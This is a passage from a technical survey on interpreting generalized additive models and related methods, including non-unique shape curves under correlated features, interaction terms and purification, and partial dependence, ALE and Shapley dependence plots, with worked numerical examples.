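f2(x2) = x2 − 2|x2| + 1

The two curves add up to the right answer for every case, both average zero, and their correlation is zero, so they increase neither the prediction error nor the penalty. The first curve falls until x1 reaches 0 and then rises steeply, while the second rises steeply and then falls. Neither looks anything like the straight line that produced the data, and there are infinitely many such pairs. In the caption of an appendix figure, Siems and colleagues acknowledge that for identical features their decorrelated curves still have a clear nonlinear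 relation to each other.

Zhang and colleagues make the objection with an example in which the features are not identical. The outcome is

min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2

where x1 and x2 are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. They fitted neural additive models with increasing values of λ. The curves became less and less correlated but remained dependent in a nonlinear way, and the separate contribution of each feature was still hard to make out. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalizing a measure of dependence that also picks up nonlinear relations.

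The example is harder than it needs to be, because the minimum contains an interaction that no additive model can represent, but its symmetry strengthens the objection. Swapping x1 and x2 doesn't change the formula, so faithful plots would show the same curve for both features. With normal features at a correlation of 0.9, using any single curve for both gives positively correlated contributions. The penalty can therefore reach zero only if the curves differ, even though the two features play identical roles. A stricter measure of dependence would have the same effect.

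Real effects can also be correlated. Let the outcome be x1 + x2, with both features standardized and a correlation of 0.9. With enough data, an ordinary fit would recover both slopes of 1. The penalty on these correct curves is nearly as high as possible, because their contributions have a correlation of 0.9. If the curves are straight lines, the only way to remove the correlation is to flatten one of them. The best such model, 1.9·x1 or 1.9·x2, leaves only 5% of the outcome's variance unexplained but gets both slopes wrong.

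Pfeuffer and colleagues make a general version of this argument and apply it to the penalty of Siems and colleagues. Their example is a model that predicts alcohol misuse from a brain scan, with age as an additional variable. Age changes the brain, and some of these changes may affect the risk of misuse. A method that forces the scan's contribution to be unrelated to age removes this part of the scan's effect, because it is predictable from age. Removing it may be right when the aim is fairness, but in a medical study it may be part of what the researchers want to measure.

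Their own remedy keeps the correlation but reduces the model's freedom. They train the image network first, then refit only its last layer together with the additional variables, using cases not used to train the network. In simulations, the estimates approached the true effects with fewer cases than when everything was trained at once. This method doesn't help when the correlation is perfect, and they tested it on images with a few additional variables, not on dozens of shape functions.

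### Choosing one feature or scoring the group

Another common response is sparsity, or preferring a model with fewer features. Sparse models are short and readable, and there is little reason to keep a feature that adds nothing. But when x1 and x2 are equal, a sparse method keeps one of them for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and a reader may conclude that the other is irrelevant. Sparsity can also remove real detail. On the Californian data, Siems and colleagues found that the L1 penalty erased the peaks in the latitude curve at San Francisco and Los Angeles.

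If the data don't determine which measurement to use, people can choose on other grounds, such as cost or how likely each is to stay reliable after the model goes into use. Zhang and colleagues would have domain experts choose among several models of nearly equal accuracy, drawn from what the literature calls a Rashomon set.

One can also keep all the features and stop scoring them separately. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, start from the observation that explainable boosting machines tend to split a shared signal evenly among highly correlated features, whereas some other methods give it all to one. An even split makes every feature in a large group look unimportant. For a group G, they propose the score

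importance of G = (1/N) · Σ over cases n of | Σ over i in G of fi(xn,i) |

A group's contributions are added up within each case before the absolute value is taken, so a transfer between two curves in the group leaves the group score unchanged. For example, with two features that are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the model 2·x1 gives them individual scores of 1 and 0, and the model 5·x1 − 3·x2 gives them 2.5 and 1.5. The group score is 1 in both models.

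The score requires no retraining, and analysts can define the groups after fitting the model. When Bosschieter and colleagues tested a feature with its exact copy, each received half the signal, and the group score was the sum of the two. They also tested an outcome that depends only on whether x is greater than z. When x and z were highly correlated, the pair scored lower than either feature alone, even though together they determine the outcome. This can happen because the score measures the size of the group's net contribution rather than its value for prediction.

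One of their applications uses 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents to predict a symptom of depression. Five of the nine groups of features scored higher than the best single feature, emotional stability. The top group, life events and trauma, includes twelve closely related measures of stressful events, and only five features from the whole group ranked in the top 20 individually. Two methods based on shuffling the data also ranked this group and personality traits as the top two, but the methods agreed less on the lower ranks. Neuropsychological tests came third, fifth or seventh depending on the method.

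The other application predicts death within 90 days of a hip replacement, from the records of 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. A group of community measures, including local income, education and internet access, scored about eight times as high as the patient's race. That comparison is fragile because race is likely to be correlated with neighbourhood, and although moving credit between measures in the group doesn't change the group's score, moving credit between the group and race does. If race and eight community measures all carried the same signal, splitting the credit evenly would give the group eight times the score of race. The real features are far from interchangeable, so this can't be the full explanation, but the ratio partly depends on how many features the analysts put on each side.

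### Does it matter which curves the model has?

The curves still describe a given model's computation exactly. The plots of 2·x1 and those of 5·x1 − 3·x2 each correctly show what their own model would predict at (1, 0). The curves are not unique because different models can fit the same data equally well. Zhang and colleagues accept that a single identifiable solution may be enough when the main task is to automate decisions, since people then need predictable behaviour.

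Even so, the choice of curves affects people who use the model. An applicant who sees a contribution of +5 from one feature and −3 from another will think that there were two strong reasons in opposite directions, when the data support only a net +2. If a lender retrains the model every year, the curves may change a lot while the predictions for typical applicants barely move, and a reviewer who approved last year's plots would have to start again. The correlation may also fail to hold in new cases, and the predictions then depend on how the model divided the effect between the features, which the training data did not determine.

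Editing is even riskier. The earlier advice was to keep an unwanted feature during training and set its curve to zero afterwards. Setting the curve for x2 to zero leaves the model 2·x1 unchanged, but it changes the other model's prediction from twice the common value to five times that value. Two teams could start with models that agree on every known case, make the same edit, and end up with models that make very different predictions.

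Non-uniqueness is a more basic problem for readings about the data, because a single curve of a correlated feature is weak evidence about that feature. A steep slope may reflect the effect of a correlated feature, and a flat curve may mean only that the signal appears in a correlated feature's curve instead. A strong opposing slope may cancel part of another curve, or it may come from a suppressor variable, which helps prediction by removing noise from another feature. A useful check before interpreting a curve is how well the contributions of the other features can reproduce it. Statistical packages for splines report measures of this kind, but Siems and colleagues knew of no software for neural additive models that did.

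Some claims hold even though the curves are not unique. The curve for median income in the Californian data hardly changed across random starts or when the penalty was added, so the claim that predicted prices rise with local income doesn't depend on one particular fit. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, found that several quite different fitting methods produced similar curves for these data wherever cases were plentiful, but warns that part of the agreement arises because the methods all favour smooth curves. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms in these data have a correlation above 0.8. The data determine the sum of the two curves for combinations that occur, so they can support a comparison between districts of small houses and districts of large ones. They provide much less evidence about what an extra room is worth when the number of bedrooms stays the same.

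## Interactions that a one-feature curve leaves out

A shape plot can hide a strong effect even when the data determine every curve uniquely. Suppose that x1 varies evenly between 0 and 1, that x2 is −1 or 1 with equal chances whatever x1 is, and that the outcome is

y = x2·sin(4πx1) + x2

When x2 = 1, the outcome goes through two full waves as x1 rises from 0 to 1, and when x2 = −1, the waves are upside down. An additive model has only one curve of x1 for both groups, and the curve with the smallest squared error is the average of the two waves, which is zero everywhere. The best curve for x2 is a straight line. The remaining error is x2·sin(4πx1), which has a mean square of ½, so the root mean squared error cannot fall below about 0.707 however much data there is.

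Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, ran this test with noise added to the outcome. A neural additive model had an error of 0.711, compared with 0.107 for their own model, which lets a feature's effect vary with the other features. Most of the 0.107 is probably noise, because the noise in a closely related experiment in the same paper has a standard deviation of 0.1.

The flat plot describes the additive model exactly, since that model ignores x1, but it badly misrepresents the data, where the wave makes up a third of the outcome's variance. The importance score from earlier would be zero for x1, and an analyst who dropped the feature for that reason would also prevent any better model from finding the wave.

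If x1 and x2 are correlated, the flat line can become a more misleading curve. Xiong and colleagues repeated the test with x2 more likely to be 1 when x1 is high, and used ρ to set the strength of the correlation. The additive model's error fell to 0.683 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.609 at ρ = 0.9. The best curve for x1 works out to ρ(2x1 − 1)·sin(4πx1). At low values of x1, most cases have x2 = −1, so the curve follows that group's wave. At high values it follows the opposite wave, and around the middle it is nearly flat. The predictions are better, but the plot shows a pattern that neither group has.

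### Terms for pairs of features

The usual remedy is to add terms that take two features at once:

link(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The second sum runs over a selected set of pairs. A model of this form is called a GA²M, and its one-feature functions are called main effects. The pneumonia model, with its ten pairs, is an example, and so is an explainable boosting machine with default settings.

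Selecting pairs is necessary because p features form p(p−1)/2 of them, so the pneumonia model's 46 features form 1,035 pairs. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* that neural models with a term for every pair ran out of memory above about a hundred features.

The boosted-tree method ranks the candidate pairs by how much each would reduce the current model's error, and adds them in that order. GAMI-Net, a neural version, considers a pair only if at least one of its features already has a main effect in the model. This saves work but can miss an interaction. If x1 and x2 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and the outcome is their product, neither has a main effect, so GAMI-Net's rule would exclude the only term that matters. Kishimoto and colleagues choose pairs during training. Their model has a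 fixed number of pair terms. Both inputs to each term start as mixtures of all the features, and training gradually sharpens each mixture until it contains a single feature. Correlated features are a problem for all these methods, because if two features are near duplicates, the data can hardly show which one interacts with a third, but the list of selected pairs may name only one.

A pair term is usually drawn as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. In the wave example, the map would have two horizontal bands, one for each value of x2. In the band for x2 = 1, the colours alternate between positive and negative as x1 rises, and in the other band the signs are reversed. To find the effect of changing x1, a reader picks the band that matches the case's value of x2, finds the difference between the contributions at the old and new values of x1, and adds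 it to the change in x1's own curve.

When a feature has several heat maps, the reader has to do this for each one. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from bicycle-hire data, where the hour of day has one curve and seven heat maps. Moving the hour from 8 to 10 in the morning on a working day lowers the predicted number of rentals by between 257 and 430 for the middle 90% of cases. Calculating the change for a particular case requires all eight terms. Refaeli and colleagues showed that pair terms also make proofs about single predictions harder.

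The gain in accuracy from adding pairs depends on the data. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, adding pairs to an explainable boosting machine reduced the error on Californian house prices from 0.559 to 0.492, as one would expect, since specifying a location takes both latitude and longitude. On census data about income, it raised the AUC only from 0.927 to 0.928. Fitting a model with and without pairs is therefore an easy way to check how much its one-feature curves leave out, although it can't detect interactions among three or more features. Those larger interactions may often matter little. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, report that a spline model with pairs ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 data sets. Versions with only one-feature terms did worse in their trials, and three-feature terms brought no significant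 improvement in initial experiments.

### Main effects as a convention

A pair term can represent anything that a one-feature curve can, since a function of x1 and x2 need not depend on x2. One can therefore move any part of a main effect into a heat map, or back out of it, without changing the model's prediction for any possible input. This does not require the features to be correlated, unlike the transfers in the last section, which left predictions unchanged only where there were data.

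Suppose a model adds one day to a patient's predicted hospital stay if the patient has either of two conditions, or both. Code each condition as 0 or 1. One version of the model has flat main effects and a heat map with a 1 in three of its four cells. Another version is

x1 + x2 − x1·x2

where each condition adds a day by itself and the heat map subtracts one when both are present. Someone reading the flat curves would conclude that neither condition matters except through an interaction. Someone reading the other version would conclude that each matters in its own right. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, draw four such versions of a single function, all with different plots.

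Continuous features behave the same way. The function x1 + x2 + x1·x2 has a main effect with slope 1 for each feature, but it can also be written as (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which has no main effects. Fitting a model to data does not necessarily determine how a function is divided between main effects and interactions. *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) fitted a Bayesian additive model to data from x1² − 2x2 + cos(3x1)·sin(5x2). In one of the solutions it reached, the separate curves for x1 and x2 were very uncertain because the pair term could represent parts of them.

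Centring every term is not enough to fix this. In the same function, x1 + x2 + x1·x2, with both features standardized and a correlation of 0.5, the pair term can be written as (x1 − 1)(x2 + 0.5) or as (x1 + 0.5)(x2 − 1). Both forms average zero over the data. The first leaves slopes of 0.5 for x1 and 2 for x2, while the second leaves slopes of 2 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so they rank the features in opposite orders.

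### Purification step by step

Lengerich and colleagues propose that a pair term should contain only what one-feature functions cannot express. They use the term "purification" for moving everything else into the main effects. For each value of x1, the pair term must average zero over the cases with that value, and likewise for each value of x2. The main effects must also average zero. These conditions come from the functional ANOVA, a way of splitting a function into parts, in the weighted form that Giles Hooker published in 2007. Under these conditions, the pair term is uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone. Exactly one set of terms meets the conditions as long as the distribution of the features is not degenerate, as it would be if two features were always equal.

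For models made of steps, such as explainable boosting machines, Lengerich and colleagues give an algorithm that works directly on the tables. In the example below, a model adds a day only if a patient has both conditions, and the four combinations are equally common. The entries are the heat map's values.

| Step | Neither | Only x2 | Only x1 | Both | Moved into a curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
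| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Subtract the average for each value of x1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.5, to x1 |
| Subtract the average for each value of x2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 and 0.25, to x2 |

The curve for x1 now averages 0.25. Moving that average to the intercept leaves the curve with values of −0.25 and 0.25. For a patient with both conditions, the intercept, the two curves and the heat map each contribute 0.25, which adds up to the original 1.

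One pass is enough here. In general, subtracting the averages for x2 can disturb those for x1, so the algorithm alternates between the two features until all the averages are close to zero. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. If a model has three-feature terms, the algorithm purifies them first and moves what it removes down to the pairs, then to the curves and finally to the intercept.

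The "either condition" model purifies to the same two curves as the "both conditions" model, but its intercept is 0.75 instead of 0.25 and the signs in its heat map are reversed. A reader who looks only at the curves cannot tell the two rules apart, so the heat map is still needed after purification.

### The same model in different populations

The purified curves depend on who is in the data. If the two conditions are independent and each affects a share p of patients, the "both conditions" model splits into

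x1·x2 = p² + p(x1 − p) + p(x2 − p) + (x1 − p)(x2 − p)

The slope for each condition is p, the share of patients who have the other condition. The last column below gives the pair term's share of the variance in the predictions, which is (1 − p)/(1 + p).

| Share of patients with each condition | Purified effect of having x1 | Variance due to the pair term |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
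| 90% | 0.9 | 5% |

All three rows describe the same model, which makes the same prediction for the same patient. A hospital where the conditions are rare would see almost only interaction, and one where they are common would see two strong separate effects. Both would be right, because the purified effect of a condition is an average over the other condition. Any statement of its size therefore has to specify a population.

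Lengerich and colleagues conclude that interaction effects have meaning only relative to a distribution of the features, and that the right one is the true distribution of the data, which in practice one has to estimate. They consider equal weights for all cells, the counts in the training data, and a smoothed version of those counts. With equal weights, the effect would be 0.5 in every row of the table, which makes hospitals easier to compare but describes only the middle one. They report that on several real data sets, effects before purification contradicted effects after it.

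### Pair terms for correlated features

When the features are correlated, purification is one of several conventions that give different results. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have both conditions, 10 have only x1, 10 have only x2 and 60 have neither. The purified effect of x1 in the "both conditions" model is then 0.44.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) derive two other conventions from two ways of computing Shapley values. The observational convention compares the average predictions for patients with and without the condition. Of the 30 patients with x1, 20 have a prediction of 1, so the effect is 0.67. The interventional convention sets x1 to 1 and then to 0 for everybody and compares the averages. This changes the prediction only for the 30 patients who have x2, so the effect is 0.30. If the conditions were independent, all three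 figures would be 0.30.

The observational figure is higher because patients with x1 are more likely to have x2 as well. That correlation can be useful information about the patients, but it can produce odd statements about a model. For example, if a model's prediction is just x1, the observational convention still gives x2 an effect of 0.52, along with a pair term that cancels it. Purification and the interventional convention both give x2 no effect in this model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) warns more generally that some interactions are not fundamental to a function and appear only when one splits it up in a particular way.

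Purification is not the only convention that gives a unique set of terms, so uniqueness can't be used to choose between the conventions. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) proves that a different constraint also gives exactly one set. Under this constraint the main effects match partial dependence plots, so in the hospital example they agree with the interventional figure. Naming the convention in a published plot would be more useful than claiming that the terms are unique.

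Purified heat maps also need care where data are thin. In the example of 100 patients, the purified pair term is 0.06 for patients with neither condition, 0.19 for those with both, and −0.38 for those with only one. The values are largest in magnitude for the rarest combinations, because the values for a few patients have to balance those for many. Readers will notice the strongest colours first, and in correlated data these often mark the combinations with the fewest patients.

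In the extreme case, every patient has both conditions or neither. The functions x1, x2 and x1·x2 then have the same values on all the data, and the averages that define purification put no weight on the cells where they differ. Purification makes the parts of a given function unique, but it does not determine which function is right, so the ambiguity between correlated features remains.

### Several curves for one feature

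Two models from 2026 avoid heat maps by giving each feature more than one curve. The conditionally additive local model (CALM) divides the cases into regions using simple conditions on the other features and draws a curve for each region. In the bicycle data, the hour has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commutes, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. In the wave example, such a plot would show two opposite waves for x1, labelled x2 = 1 and x2 = −1.

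Training begins with an opaque model that can pick up interactions, by default boosted trees. For each feature, the method measures how much the feature's effect in that model varies from case to case, then looks for a condition on another feature that splits the cases into regions where the effect varies less. It keeps the splits that bring a sum of curves closest to the opaque model, then fits the final curves to the data. It cannot find an interaction that the opaque model missed. By default, each feature has at most four curves, and each region is defined by at most two other features.

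*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tests CALM on three artificial problems and reports the share of the outcome's variance that each model explains.

| Interaction in the data | Additive | With pairs | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of x3 switches with the sign of x2 | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Curve of x3 switches with the signs of x1 and x2 | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
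| Smooth product of functions of x2 and x3 | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

CALM, which itself works by sharp switches, does best on data that contain them. On 24 real data sets, it beat an additive boosting machine on 11 and tied on 13, counting only differences larger than the variation between folds. Against the same machine with pairwise interactions, it won once, tied 12 times and lost 11 times. On average, CALM added about eight curves to the additive model, while the pairwise version added about 15 heat maps. In a study, 25 participants answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly from CALM's plots and 34% from heat maps, though the study did not balance the order of the two across participants.

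The hour's curve doesn't show every jump that a change in the hour causes. The temperature and the year have different curves before and after 6:30 a.m., so moving the hour past that point also switches those curves. A dotted line on the hour's plot marks the point, and the extra change can be from 36 to 334 rentals.

The height of each curve is also partly a convention. In the plot, 8 in the morning contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. But one can raise the hour's whole working-day curve by some amount and lower the contribution of "working day" by the same amount, with a balancing shift for days off. These shifts change no predictions and keep everything centred. They also don't affect the change from 8 to 10 in the morning, which is −353 on a working day, so differences along one curve are safer to report than its heights. The paper leaves the identifiability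 of CALM to future work.

Neural additive experts, the model that Xiong and colleagues tested on the wave, let a feature's effect vary continuously. Each feature has several small networks (four in the main experiments), and each network outputs a candidate contribution. Another component computes weights from all the features, and the feature's contribution is the weighted average of its candidates. The plot shows a band from the lowest candidate to the highest, and the contribution always lies inside it, even for inputs unlike the training data.

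A penalty on disagreement between the proposals narrows the band. Xiong and colleagues measure the result with an additivity score, the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value accounts for, averaged over features. On Californian house prices they found:

| Penalty | Additivity | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
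| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

Unrestricted boosted trees had an error of 0.443. Adding a penalty of 1 reduces accuracy only a little, but making the model fully additive reduces it a lot.

Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature as the complete explanation, whereas the number of heat maps can grow with the square of the number of features. But a reader needs more than one plot per feature. A wide band shows that the effect of longitude depends on something else, but not what, and finding the value for a particular house requires the weights, which depend on every feature. Xiong and colleagues do draw separate interaction plots for this purpose. The model also has to assign each interaction to some feature. Their proof builds the product of two features within one feature's contribution, but could equally build it within the other's.

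### Products in place of sums

Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, multiply one-feature functions instead of adding them. The wave example suits this approach, since

x2·sin(4πx1) + x2 = x2·(1 + sin(4πx1))

One function of x1 and one of x2 are enough, and the plot for x1 shows the wave. Liu and Hiabu's demonstration uses the outcome x1²·x2·(1 + x3), where x3 averages −1. Because 1 + x3 averages zero, partial dependence plots for x1 were almost flat in every model they fitted. The factor for x1 in their product model recovered the U-shape of x1².

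A single product of one-feature functions can represent only a narrow class of functions. *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models* (2025) gives the example (1 + x1)(1 + x2) + k·x2, which is not a product unless k is zero, and adds a separate sum of one-feature functions to handle such cases. Liu and Hiabu instead add up several stages, each of which is one product minus another. All the functions in both products are positive, so increasing the value of any one of them always increases the product it belongs to.

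Each feature has two plotted curves in each stage, a backbone and a tilt. The backbone is the geometric mean of the feature's functions in the two products, and a value near zero switches the stage off. The tilt is half the logarithm of the ratio of those functions, and it shows which one is larger. Backbones multiply across features, and tilts add. In the wave example, x1 would have a wavy backbone and no tilt, while x2 would have a tilt that sets the sign.

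Liu and Hiabu's models had the lowest error among the interpretable methods on five of 27 data sets, with a single split into training and test data. An explainable boosting machine with pairwise interactions also led on five, and an older product method led on 13. On data about social mobility, Liu and Hiabu's model had an error of 9.5, against 20.2 for the boosting machine. Earlier research had found these data additive on a logarithmic scale. Since a logarithm turns products into sums, an additive model with a log link might have done well too, but the comparison did not include one. Liu and Hiabu acknowledge that the boosting machine is still the better choice for largely additive problems.

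A product is harder to read than a sum because the effect of one factor depends on the size of all the others. The stages can also correct each other. In a two-stage model of Californian house prices, the longitude factors peak near Los Angeles and San Francisco, and the latitude factor peaks near the Bay Area. Their product is therefore too high in an inland area where two of the peaks cross, and the second stage subtracts the excess. Someone who read only the first stage would find a price premium in the desert that the full model does not predict.

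Liu and Hiabu name non-uniqueness as the main limitation. If the data leave some combinations of features empty, one can double a factor in one region and halve its partner there without changing any prediction for the observed cases. When they fitted a stage to different resamples of the same data, they got two distinct backbones. Before averaging, their software discards fits that don't resemble a chosen reference, which is part of why the published curve is smooth and stable.

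## Curves computed for models that are not additive

Many analysts use an ordinary neural network or a set of boosted trees and compute a curve for each feature after training. The curve looks like a shape plot but only summarizes the model. The model doesn't use the curve to make predictions, and the curves for all the features don't add up to its predictions unless the model is additive. Different ways of summarizing the same model can also give very different curves.

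### Averages that hide opposite effects

The most common summary is the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To find the height of the curve for age at 40, one sets every patient's age to 40, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives the whole curve. For a feature xj and a value v,

PD(v) = (1/N) · Σ over cases n of f(v, other features of case n)

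If the model is additive, overwriting one feature changes only that feature's contribution, so the partial dependence plot has the same shape as the feature's own curve. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes additive models as supplying these plots directly, with no risk of hidden interactions. With a log-odds link, this is true only if one averages the log-odds, because averaging the probabilities gives a different curve.

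For other models the average can hide a lot. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, generated 1,000 cases from

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if X3 is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. When X3 is positive, the outcome rises with X2 at a slope of 5, and when X3 is negative, it falls at the same rate. They fitted boosted trees and drew the partial dependence plot for X2, which was nearly flat. At X2 = 0.6, for example, X2 adds about 3 to the predictions for half the cases and subtracts about 3 for the other half. Someone with only this plot would conclude that the model hardly uses X2, although X2 accounts for most of the variation in the predictions.

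They propose drawing the separate curves before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the model's predictions for one case as one feature varies and the others stay at that case's values. The partial dependence plot is the average of all the ICE curves. In the example, the ICE plot has two bundles of lines, one rising and one falling, which cross in the middle. Colouring the lines by X3 would show where the difference comes from.

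Goldstein and colleagues also fitted a random forest to Boston house prices. The partial dependence plot for home age was close to flat, with perhaps a slight fall. When they shifted the ICE curves to all start at zero, the curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. The predicted price tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and to fall in districts with smaller ones.

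If all the ICE curves for a feature are parallel, the model has no interaction involving that feature. A partial dependence plot alone can't establish this. But *VINE* (2019) points out that with thousands of cases, the lines in an ICE plot cover one another. It also notes that ICE plots share the other weaknesses of partial dependence, the most serious of which involves correlated features.

### Averages over impossible inputs

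When the analyst overwrites one feature and keeps the rest, some of the resulting cases could not exist. *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Grömping, 2020) gives the example of a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall. The model still returns a prediction for such a case, and that prediction counts as much in the average as any other. Even where the combination is possible, the model may have had no training data near it, in which case its prediction depends largely on the fitting method.

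In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) demonstrated the problem with 200 cases in which x1 and x2 are nearly equal and the outcome is exactly x1 + x2², so the true effect of x1 is a straight line. He fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. Computing partial dependence at x1 = 0.2 requires pairing 0.2 with every observed x2, including the highest, although in the data a low x1 always comes with a low x2. The tree greatly overestimated the outcome for these unseen pairs, so the curve was much too high at its left end.

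Partial dependence curves can be wrong even when the model predicts well. In a second test, Apley added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 new samples. The networks' cross-validated accuracy was about as high as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too far off to be of much use.

Averaging instead over only the real cases whose x1 is close to 0.2 gives a curve that combines the effects of both features, because those cases also have a low x2. In Apley's example, the curve would roughly follow x1 + x1² instead of x1. Regressing the outcome on x1 and leaving out x2 makes the same mistake.

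Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid both problems in this example. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the range of x1 into intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the prediction with x1 at the upper edge and again with x1 at the lower edge, keeping the case's other features, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
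4. Add up the averages from left to right and centre the result.

Every input in the calculation is close to a real case. The contribution of x2 is the same in both predictions of a pair, so it cancels. With a perfect model of x1 + x2², each difference would equal the width of the interval, and the sum would be a straight line. Apley's ALE curves were close to the truth for the tree and for all 50 networks. They need only two predictions per case, whereas a partial dependence plot with 50 points needs 50.

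Molnar and colleagues note that predictions for unrealistic inputs are appropriate for studying how sensitive a model is to a feature outside the range of its data. These predictions are, however, a poor basis for claims about real patients or borrowers.

### What accumulated local effects still mix

If a model is additive, ALE gives the correct curves however strongly the features are correlated. When there is an interaction as well as a correlation, different stretches of the curve come from different kinds of case. Grömping works this out for

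y = 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2

where x1 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and x2 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. For any single case, the effect of x2 is a straight line with a slope of −0.5 + 0.1·x1. The partial dependence plot is a straight line with a slope of 0.5, whatever the correlation. Her formula for ALE gives these slopes:

| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Slope at x2 = 40 | Slope at x2 = 50 | Slope at x2 = 60 |
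|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

When x1 and x2 are negatively correlated, cases with a low x2 tend to have a high x1 and therefore a steep slope in x2, while cases with a high x2 tend to have a shallow one. The ALE curve joins these slopes and so bends, although the model's prediction is a straight line in x2 for every case. Grömping considers this a conceptual flaw and prefers partial dependence. Apley had already described the behaviour and argued that it is unclear whether one-feature effects mean anything by themselves when the interaction is strong.

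Neither curve reliably shows what would happen to a particular case. When the correlation is −0.9, a typical case with x2 = 40 has an x1 of 13.6. Raising its x2 to 60 raises the prediction by 17.2, but the partial dependence and ALE curves both rise by only 10 over that range. An ICE curve would give the right figure if the model extrapolates correctly.

Many models do not extrapolate well. Grömping fitted two random forests with different settings to simulated data in which the features had a correlation of −0.9. Both forests accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the training data. Across a full grid of feature values, including combinations that hardly ever occur, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a correctly specified linear model. In the worse forest, the partial dependence curve for x2 was almost flat, while the ALE curve had roughly the right slope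 in the middle of the range but fell slightly towards the ends. Her preference for partial dependence is therefore convincing for models that extrapolate well, but the ALE curve can be closer to the truth for flexible models with strongly correlated features.

She also proposes a compromise, which is to sort the cases into groups by the correlated feature, average the ICE curves within each group, and draw each average only over the values that occur in that group. In data on 392 cars, the resulting plot shows predicted fuel economy falling steeply with engine size among the least powerful cars and hardly at all among the most powerful.

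### Shapley dependence plots

Shapley values divide one prediction among the features, but analysts often plot them for many cases together. A Shapley dependence plot shows each case as a dot, with a feature's value on the horizontal axis and that feature's Shapley value on the vertical axis.

To compute a Shapley value, the analyst needs a rule for what to predict when only some features are known. The interventional version keeps the known features at the case's values, fills in the others from cases in the data, and averages the model's predictions. This is the partial dependence calculation for a group of features, and it uses the same impossible inputs. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this prediction when the feature is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the features.

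For many models the dots scatter around a curve instead of lying on it. Bordt and von Luxburg explain why. They prove that each rule for the value of partly known inputs corresponds to exactly one way of writing the model as a sum of terms for single features, pairs and larger groups. The Shapley value of feature 1 is then

φ1 = f1 + ½·(pair terms that include feature 1) + ⅓·(three-feature terms that include it) + ...

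Each interaction is split equally among its features. In the example of Goldstein and colleagues, the effect of X2 is entirely an interaction with X3. When X2 = 0.6 and X3 is positive, the interaction adds 3 to the prediction, and each feature gets 1.5. The dots for X2 therefore form two crossing lines with slopes of 2.5 and −2.5. The plot shows the opposite effects that partial dependence hides, but a reader who treated the slope as the effect of changing X2 would underestimate its size by half, because the other half is in the plot for X3.

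If a model has no interactions, the formula reduces to f1. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional Shapley values then recover the curves of the additive model, even when the features are correlated. Observational Shapley values, which average over cases similar to the one being explained, recover them only when the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg also define extended Shapley values with separate terms for groups of up to n features. These recover any additive model whose interactions involve at most n features. In a check with standard approximation software, the plotted Shapley values for one feature of an additive model lay almost exactly on that feature's shape curve.

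This result justifies reading a Shapley dependence plot as a shape plot when the model is known to be additive, but not inferring a model's structure from a set of Shapley values. Different functions can have the same Shapley values, and one can't tell from a single prediction's values whether they came from separate effects or from interactions. A feature can even have a value of zero while taking part in several interactions that cancel. Bordt and von Luxburg say they do not claim that Shapley values are a suitable explanation for every function.

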